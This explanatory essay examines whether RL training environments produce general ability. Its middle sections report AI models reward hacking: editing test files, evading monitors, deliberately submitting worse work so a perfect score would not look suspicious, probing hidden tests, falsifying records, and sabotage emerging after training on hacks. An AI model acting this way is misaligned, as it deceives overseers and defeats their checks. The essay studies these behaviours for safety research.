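Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agrees that benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness but thinks models have become broadly capable anyway. In his earlier *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), he responded to people who expected a sudden jump in progress once AI companies replaced crude environments with good ones. He argued that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that these improvements had probably driven a substantial part of recent progress. The trend therefore already reflected them, and further improvements would be needed to sustain it.

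Greenblatt considered several ways this could be wrong. Companies might have only just begun serious work on environments, but they would then be taking effort away from other projects that were probably almost as valuable. Models might learn to build environments for themselves, but he expected their help to grow gradually.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's conclusion that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI extensively in research. Better environments may have contributed, since Greenblatt thinks companies now use a great deal of AI labour to build them, but the figure doesn't isolate their effect.

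A trend in well-defined tasks also can't show how broadly models have improved, because it could stay steady if developers fitted their models to benchmarks to the same extent every year. Greenblatt allowed for this in a footnote, where he expected ability on easily checked tasks to exceed real-world usefulness, though he thought usefulness would still be high.

By August 2026, Greenblatt was arguing that models had improved across many kinds of work. In Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he guesses that the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos model are very different from the work people give it, but he thinks transfer and a small amount of training on realistic work make up for much of the difference. In his experience, models are extremely good at tasks with quick feedback and fairly good at the rest of research and engineering. He finds it hard to name any kind of work, even work that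 is hard to check, in which models have not improved greatly since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Greenblatt suggests that varied environments can teach a model to learn quickly in new situations. He estimates that a current model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He puts the equivalent for Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet at about a day of human study.

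This is good evidence against the extreme view that models have improved only on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about environments, because Mythos also differs from GPT-4 in pretraining, size and many other ways. Greenblatt is also relying on his impressions from using the models, and says of transfer that "it seems okay".

### Patel's doubts about work that doesn't fit

Developers can copy some kinds of real work into environments much more easily than others. In a 2026 conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, Patel asked why models had improved so much more slowly at operating websites than at mathematics. The results of website tasks are easy to check, since an ordered parcel, for example, is either on its way or not. Patel answered that practice on websites lacks what he called "grindability". A training program can copy a code repository into hundreds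 of identical containers and let a model attempt the same change in each. But it can't run a thousand attempts at the same purchase on Amazon, because the site blocks automated visitors, and building copies of every website takes a lot of work.

Identical copies matter because GRPO compares attempts from the same starting state. When a model trades in a financial market on two different days, any difference in its results may be due to the market. Patel described this as a naive theory from someone outside the laboratories, but it fits the fact that suppliers can charge large sums for faithful copies of commercial software.

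In the August interview, Patel extended the point to work that takes months and depends on other people, such as running a business or negotiating a trade agreement. Nobody can put such work in a container, and a company may not be able to tell whether its training has made a model better at it. Patel argued that a very bright graduate with no experience would not know how to negotiate with Iran.

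Greenblatt replied that a fast learner would do well after some time to practise and consult people, and that most fields are shallower than they look. He proposed keeping some kinds of task out of training to test how well skills transfer to them, and testing models on unfamiliar real-world tasks that take a few days. Success on those tasks would make success over longer periods more likely, though not certain. Patel said that how much skills transfer to such work is an empirical question.

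### Open mathematical problems

Unsolved mathematics problems can be used to test models without the risk of leaked answers. A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found, and no developer can have put it into a benchmark or a near-copy of one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel traces how quickly models became good enough for such a test. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from school competitions, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

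In 2026, models solved hundreds of important open problems, including many that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had tried for decades to solve. One model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

A model's disproof of the long-standing conjecture about the unit distance problem is especially hard to explain as fitting to known answers. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. As Patel told Sanderson, the disproof seems to have taken so long partly because most people believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it. A model that had merely absorbed the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it too.

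These results count against a strong reading of Sutskever's analogy, in which contest practice produces little beyond contest results. But developers probably did not rely on contest problems alone. Patel assumes that mathematicians also wrote harder training problems designed to require connections between different fields. A model that solves an open problem may therefore have greatly extended skills it had already practised extensively, in a domain where people or programs can check the answer. Its success shows that training can take a model well beyond any existing mathematics benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the same training helps with unrelated tasks such as handling a customer's refund.

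Patel also acknowledges limits within mathematics, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. But Patel observes that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

The mathematical results helped change Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models excel at. Progress comes largely from persistence and combining known ideas, and a developer can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. Models that are very good at this work could speed up the development of models that are good at everything else.

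Patel's new forecast doesn't depend on existing environments having produced general ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, though far better than GPT-3 at nearly all of it. He has instead changed his mind about how much a narrow ability could achieve if that ability is in AI research.

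One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that this takes the hardest part for granted. Before a model can improve on a measure, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the model can't exploit, then build the data and environments for it. Patel answers that developers can measure progress in pretraining directly, by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For general intelligence, he proposes measures that don't depend on any particular training method, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Developers could train for the video-game measure by building many games that resemble the test. They could also train on mathematics that resembles open problems, but the open problems themselves have no known solutions to copy.

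## What models learn from faulty graders

Graders that a model can't exploit are hard to build, even for small tasks. A grader checks for evidence that the work is done, such as a test result or a database entry, and a model can sometimes produce that evidence without doing the work. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

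Graders for language models have similar gaps. Some tests check too little. If the test for the broken web server only requests one page, a model can pass by replacing the whole site with a blank page. Sometimes the model can find the answer, as when a repository's history contains the fix. When a second model acts as judge, the work's appearance can sway it, and it may give a high mark to a confident report with many citations because it never opens the cited pages.

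EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader. One of the simplest passes any program that contains a particular comment. A harder one computes the expected answer from the same inputs it has passed to the submitted program, so the program can change the expected answer by tampering with them.

### Why training finds the gaps

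Reinforcement learning treats a correct solution and a trick that fools the grader alike if they earn the same reward. If a model tries a trick once in 1,000 attempts, a run with 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would include it about 640 times. If the trick earns reward, the updates make it more common. Tricks can also spread faster than solutions, because a trick such as switching off the tests can work on many tasks, while a correct solution usually works on only one.

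In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an environment for studying this process, the model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. A number puzzle with the same weakness shows how training goes wrong:

1. The instruction is to make 172 from the numbers 3, 7 and 25. The test file calculates the value of the model's answer and passes it if the value is 172.
2. The model makes eight attempts. Two find the answer, 7 × 25 − 3, and five get it wrong. The remaining attempt gives 7 × 25, which is 175, and changes the 172 in the test file to 175.
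3. The grader runs the test file, and three attempts pass. Under GRPO, each of the three has an advantage of +1.29, including the one that edited the test. The five failures have −0.77.
4. On a harder puzzle, no attempt finds the answer, but one edits the test. It has an advantage of +2.65.
5. After many puzzles, nearly every attempt edits the test. The average reward is close to 1, and the model may be no better at arithmetic.

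The harder puzzle does the most damage because cheating is the only behaviour that training on it strengthens. If no attempt had edited the test, all eight would have had the same score and the model would have learned nothing. Impossible tasks have the same effect, so including them in a collection can teach the model to cheat as well as waste computing time.

Warm starts can make hacking more likely. *Countdown-Code* reports that even a small amount of cheating in the supervised examples led to hacking during reinforcement learning in models that otherwise resisted it. Developers usually pick those examples by the grader's score, so a faulty grader lets the cheating ones through.

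### Higher scores without more skill

Let $s$ be the share of tasks a model really solves, and $h$ the share of the remaining tasks on which it fools the grader. With a pass/fail grader, its average reward is

$$\bar{r} = s + (1-s)h.$$

If $s$ stays at 30% while $h$ rises from zero to 80%, the average reward rises from 30% to 86%. Held-out tasks with the same kind of grader have the same flaw, so the score on them rises too, and the trick looks like a general improvement.

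Even testing a model on a grader with a different flaw may not reveal that it has learned to hack. EleutherAI trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. After training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were told to, while Qwen models did so only when told to.

A surer check is to run the same tasks with a sound grader, which EleutherAI's library includes for this purpose. Another is to use tasks that no honest attempt can pass. ImpossibleBench creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so any solution that passes must be a hack.

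A model that cheats may lower its score to avoid suspicion, so checking for implausibly high scores is not a reliable way to catch cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR recorded more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

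### Repairs and their limits

The puzzle's fault is easy to repair. The grader can keep its own copy of the test file and run that copy after the attempt ends, so the model's edits don't affect the score. Builders can also remove answers from the container, add tests with new inputs, and read a sample of high-scoring attempts. But these repairs fix gaps that someone has already noticed.

Developers can also have a second program, called a monitor, read each attempt and reduce the reward when it detects a hack. But the monitor then becomes part of the grader, so training favours hacks that it misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. In earlier experiments, models learned cheats too subtle for a judging model to catch, or wrote text that impersonated the judge. A monitor that works well at the start of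 training may therefore miss most hacks by the end.

Hu and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, their method confines the update to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this removed hacks, including some the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

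In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave versions of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model "character training", meant to instil rules or values, and then trained them in coding environments with exploitable graders. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on new tasks.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat may change in other ways too. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first taught a pretrained model about several hacks, such as stopping the test program early with a code that signals success. They described the hacks either in the model's instructions or in synthetic documents, which are artificial articles and reports that present chosen claims as fact. They then trained the model in coding environments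 that Anthropic had used for its own models, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these hacks.

The model learned to hack, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in evaluations unrelated to passing code tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing harmful ones in about half of its responses. When they asked for help with code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

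The most effective change to the training instructions was an added line saying that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens a character that also sabotages and lies. They argue that rewarding a hack the instructions permit strengthens that character less, because using it doesn't imply bad character.

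This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of the wording. One version says the training run is meant to find weaknesses in the environments and asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Another forbids hacks and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

The timing or form of the permission seems to matter. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to give it in advance by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or hard-coding the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent the other misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues add that even permission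 in the instructions is only a partial remedy, since models trained with it can still generalize badly.

The Anthropic study shows that learning to hack can cause other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and explained the hacks to the models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and environments. The models consistently learned to hack, but other misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs. The worst individual examples came from models whose instructions described the hacks, though some models trained on documents about the hacks misbehaved more often overall.

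A production run at OpenAI also did not show the expected spread of misbehaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. They found no case in which the model took on a villainous persona, and no misbehaviour on two of the tests from the Anthropic study.

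This counts less against Anthropic's account than it seems to, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout that part of o3's training and the model had little cheating to generalize from. The run does show that a large amount of reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect. The British results are stronger evidence against the account, because those models did learn to hack.

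In a test that pushed it hard towards a goal, the o3 model falsified records in 95.2% of attempts at the end of this training run. Safety training later reduced that to 0.7%. During the run, the model also came to think more often about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, in tests of both ability and conduct. In the conduct tests, the share of attempts in which it remarked that it might be in a test of conduct rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tasks of that kind.

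### Whether a model follows its grader

A model can think about its grader without doing what the grader rewards, and it can also cheat without thinking about the grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for a model that works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The program in the boat race hacked its reward without any idea of what a reward was. A language model might seek reward without hacking it, if it left the tests alone only because it expected a grader to catch any tampering.

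Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it produces good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separate reward-seeking from good behaviour by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

Take two ways of building a list in Python, a short form called a comprehension and an ordinary loop. The researchers train one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which OpenAI's grader favours comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Let $G$ stand for the grader, $D$ for the opposing party, $f$ for comprehensions and $\neg f$ for loops. The measure is

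$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often that copy writes comprehensions. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might assume users like them too, and write them to please the users.

The researchers applied this to four stages of one o3 training run, again without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained a separate copy for each direction of each belief, which took 36 copies per stage. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three parties grew during training. Its preferences among those three changed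 comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb the documents better. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it can't finish the work without that tool. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

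| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They made it more honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% rate of broken promises might conclude that the model kept its word on principle. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

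To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose motives they knew. They trained three versions of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short tasks the measure identified the right party each time, but on the other three tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in the GPT-OSS model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those hacks.

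However, the trend over training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause.

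### Why a habit spreads during training

Whether reward-seeking is a quirk of o3 or a general result of reinforcement learning depends on what makes a habit more common. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework meant to measure this, called Trait Selection Decomposition.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate study, approaches the same question with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution. Let $z$ be the amount of a trait in an attempt, for example 1 if the model reasons about its grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. The change in the trait's average level is then

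$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The first term, a covariance, is positive when attempts with the trait gain more probability than attempts without it. Suppose 20% of attempts include reasoning about the grader, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as probable. The trait's share rises to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. The second term covers changes in the trait within the same attempt. It is zero for traits visible in the text. It matters for traits inside the model, because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update.

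The equation is true by algebra for any update. To get a prediction, one has to say what determines $w$. In an idealized update of size $\eta$, each attempt gains probability in proportion to how far its reward $R$ lies above the average $\bar{R}$, so $w = 1 + \eta(R - \bar{R})$. For a trait present in a share $q$ of attempts, the change is then

$$\Delta q = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, z) = \eta\,q(1-q)(u - v),$$

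where $u$ and $v$ are the average rewards with and without the trait. This is the replicator equation for two competing types, which biologists use to describe natural selection. It shows that a trait can spread without causing any reward. If a model happens to reason about its grader in the same attempts in which it checks its work, reinforcement learning strengthens both habits.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation by training a model with GRPO on school mathematics problems and tracking three features of its internal activity. One occurred more often in high-reward attempts, one occurred less often, and one showed no relation to reward. In runs of 20 steps, a feature's initial relation to reward was associated with the direction in which it changed, but the size of the change varied between features. The equation accurately accounted for these changes.

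*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One possible reason is that narrow tricks get less practice when training is spread over more environments. If a developer splits 100,000 attempts evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 10,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

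In the essay's toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate after training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

$$M^{*} \approx C\,p_0^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the initial probability of reward-seeking, $M^{*}$ is the variety at which it takes over, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants.

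The hypothesis still rests on the essay's untested assumption that reward-seeking carries over better than local tricks. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying their framework on several training pipelines and models, but an accurate account of how traits change within a run does not by itself establish the effect of training on more varied environments. Testing that effect requires comparing runs that use equal compute but different numbers of environments, using a measure such as the grader gap at the end of each run. The o3 results don't provide this comparison because they follow one run over time.

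The same reasoning applies to good general habits, such as checking one's work, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over them. When graders are accurate, a model that does the task properly and a model that aims for a high score earn the same reward, so training favours neither. When a grader is faulty, the model that aims for a high score earns more. Adding 1,000 environments with faulty graders therefore gives reward-seeking an advantage that adding 1,000 with accurate graders would not.

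## How to tell general improvement from environment-specific gains

Even when every grader is accurate, a model may have learned mainly how its training environments work. To check, an evaluator can test it on tasks increasingly different from those it was trained on and measure how much of its improvement remains. The table lists these tests from the smallest change to the largest.

| What is new in the test | What a gain rules out | What a gain leaves open |
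|---|---|---|
| The tasks | The model only memorized solutions to its training tasks | It may have learned this environment's menus, data and grader |
| Their difficulty | It only perfected easy tasks | It may still know only this environment |
| The wording or interface | It depends on exact phrases, tool names or a reply format | It may still know only this software |
| The environment, for the same kind of work | It knows only one product | It may have learned conventions that all such software shares |
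| The kind of work | It improved in only one field | The tests may share a harness or a style of grader with the training |
| Real work instead of a test | It improved only on benchmarks | People may have given it better tools or more suitable tasks |

The order holds only if each test also includes the changes listed above it. For example, much of the function-calling gain that Wang and colleagues reported seems to have come from a tool interface the model already knew. A test that changes the subject but keeps a familiar interface is therefore weaker than it looks.

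Every test also needs a score from before training, because a model that completes 60% of tasks in unfamiliar software after training may have completed 58% before it.

### New tasks from the same source

Many benchmarks split one collection of problems into a training set and a test set. A good score on the test set is supposed to show that a model has learned more than the answers it practised. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test no longer works for reinforcement learning.

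They trained one copy of a model on the training split and another copy, the oracle, on the test split itself. Both copies then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the share of the oracle's score that the other copy fails to reach:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of test problems a copy solves in one attempt. If the oracle scored 80% and the other copy 60%, the gap would be 25%. The actual gaps for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with GRPO, were close to zero:

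| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on a tenth of the training split | Trained on the whole training split | Oracle | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| DeepScaler (harder competition problems) | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

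The oracle had trained on the exact test problems and still scored at most 0.4 points higher. The gap never exceeded 1.6% in the other trials, which included a smaller Qwen model, a Llama model, the DAPO algorithm, and questions on logic and general knowledge.

A test split is useful because it reveals memorization: a model that has memorized its training problems does well on those and badly on new ones. If practising the test problems gives no advantage, a good score on them is no better evidence than a good score on the training problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress.

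They contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, which produced much larger gaps. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on MATH after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training split and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test split, a relative gap of 35%. But it had scored 68.8% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning lowered its score even on the problems it had trained on. The same happened on GSM8K. On HeadQA, the score after fine-tuning on the test split equals the original score to two decimal places for both sizes of model, which suggests an error in the published figures. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of a special problem with reinforcement learning.

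### What a small gap means

A near-zero gap can also be a good sign. In statistics, a model generalizes well if it does about as well on new examples as on the ones it learned from. Similarly, a student who scores the same on an unseen exam as on one she has practised has learned the subject, or at least that style of exam. On this reading, the benchmarks were tests for memorization, and the results showed none.

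The oracle's scores support this reading. After five passes through the MATH test problems, it still got 26% wrong, so it can't have memorized all the answers. GRPO can't supply an answer that the model never produces in its attempts, so the oracle's score is a limit on what this algorithm does with this model rather than on what the benchmark can measure. MATH still separates models of different sizes, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% and the 3-billion-parameter one 64.6%.

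On three of the four benchmarks, training on a tenth of the problems gave at least 90% of the improvement from training on all of them. The model must have learned something that helps with nearly every problem in the collection, perhaps more careful reasoning or how to present an answer. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the questions added 21 points, and so few questions are very unlikely to have taught the model enough medicine to explain that gain.

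Under either reading, an evaluator has to change more than the tasks to learn how a model performs on problems from other sources. A near-zero gap only rules out memorization of particular problems.

### Harder tasks, unfamiliar subjects and changed rules

Chen and colleagues made three such changes. To test the effect of difficulty, they had another language model sort MATH problems into five levels. They then trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on each level and tested every copy on all five. The copies' average scores ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest problems, however, the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52%, the same as the untrained model, while the copy trained on the hardest level scored 64%.

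That 64% comes from problems the copy had practised. On new problems of the same level, training on the hardest level raised the score only from 50.0% to 52.5%, a gain of one problem out of 40. So the average over all levels seems to have hidden a real gap between practised and new problems. But the smaller model did the opposite, gaining 3 points on the practised problems and 25 on the new ones. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on the new problems, which inflates those scores. With 40 problems per level, the results are too erratic to settle whether the gap grows with difficulty. Reporting scores by level is still sensible, because an average doesn't show where a gain came from.

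Moving to harder tasks in the same environment is a mild change, since the skills models learned on easy tasks mostly carried over to hard ones in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

The test of unfamiliar subjects changed the content of the problems and kept their form. Chen and colleagues represented 44,785 problems as vectors that capture their meaning, and trained models on 2,000 that lay close together. They sorted the rest into five groups by distance from the training problems and tested the models on 80 problems from each group. These are the changes in score compared with the untrained models:

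| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The researchers stress the losses in the farthest group, but 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80 and could be chance. The steady decline across all five groups in both models is better evidence, although the two rows are not independent because both models answered the same problems. An evaluator who looked at only one group would have judged the training a clear success if it was the closest group and useless if it was the farthest.

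The last test used MATH problems rewritten so that a familiar rule no longer held. One problem defines speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours. The answer under that rule is 1/60, but the trained model gave the usual 60. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 94% of them clear and solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

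Chen and colleagues go too far in describing these models as reciting instead of reasoning, since the models followed the new rule about 40% of the time. The researchers also did not test the untrained models on the altered problems. Those models may have ignored the new rules at least as often, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning made models more or less likely to ignore them.

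### The same task in different words

In Calendar Gym, a meeting-scheduling environment, the success rate fell from about 90% to about 40% when instructions described calendars in ordinary words instead of giving their identifiers. The agent has only a limited view of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the agent has to find the right calendar, learn which changes it is allowed to make, and take the steps in a workable order. If the instruction includes the identifier, the agent doesn't have to find the calendar.

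The 50-point difference therefore reflects a missing skill as well as sensitivity to wording. An office worker who asks for "the design team's calendar" expects the agent to find it. On a benchmark that always supplies the identifier, the agent would look nearly perfect. Further training on that benchmark could add at most 10 points and would not improve its ability to find the identifier itself.

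Calendar Gym's figures compare two wordings but don't show the effect of training. To measure that, a developer could train a model on the wording with identifiers and test it on both wordings before and after. If its score rose from 90% to 98% with identifiers but only from 40% to 41% on the other wording, the model would have become better at following explicit instructions. If the second score rose to 65% instead, the model would also have learned something about finding information for itself.

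An evaluator can change the harness in the same way, as Bai and colleagues did with their single-harness model.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, goes further by changing the whole environment. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps the games in its main test private, so a model can't get far by memorizing solutions.

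ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when the record gets long. These are the best scores of two OpenAI models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
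| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% required the adapter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, although a difference of about 30 points between two harnesses supports a sceptical reading of the score. The adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep what it has worked out, but the model still has to discover the rules. In the September test, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

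But it is easy to mistake a change in the harness's settings for a better model. In July, before either Astra model, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping and condensing GPT-5.6's reasoning tripled its score without any change to its weights. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same harness for both. With the Standard harness, the newer Astra model scores 7.6 points higher than the older one, but with the adapter the two are indistinguishable because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to improve.

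Even those 7.6 points can't be credited to training environments, because OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models. A game that is new to a model may also still be of a familiar kind, since anyone can play sample games on ARC Prize's website and a developer could build thousands more in the same style for training. According to Faisal, the winning entry in ARC Prize's own contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs offline, so work aimed at this one benchmark can raise scores a lot.

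The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, called the September result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported user complaints alongside the perfect score. Complaints don't measure how often a model fails, so answering Marcus's question requires records of actual work.

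### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published such records for its own researchers, who hand many of their tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
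| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is better evidence of useful improvement than any benchmark score, because the researchers needed the work done and did not write the tasks as a test. It also fits METR's findings. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) base the title's claim on tests of public models and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

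From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These rates cover a single period, so they don't show which kind of work improved. But the gap between them makes an overall average a poor guide to which tasks an agent can be trusted with.

The average success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks researchers hand over and coding makes up the rest, the average is 36%. If monitoring grows to 40%, the average is 47%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem.

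Coverage of an earlier OpenAI report, from September, points to other limits. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, so the true success rates were lower if those outcomes were mostly failures.

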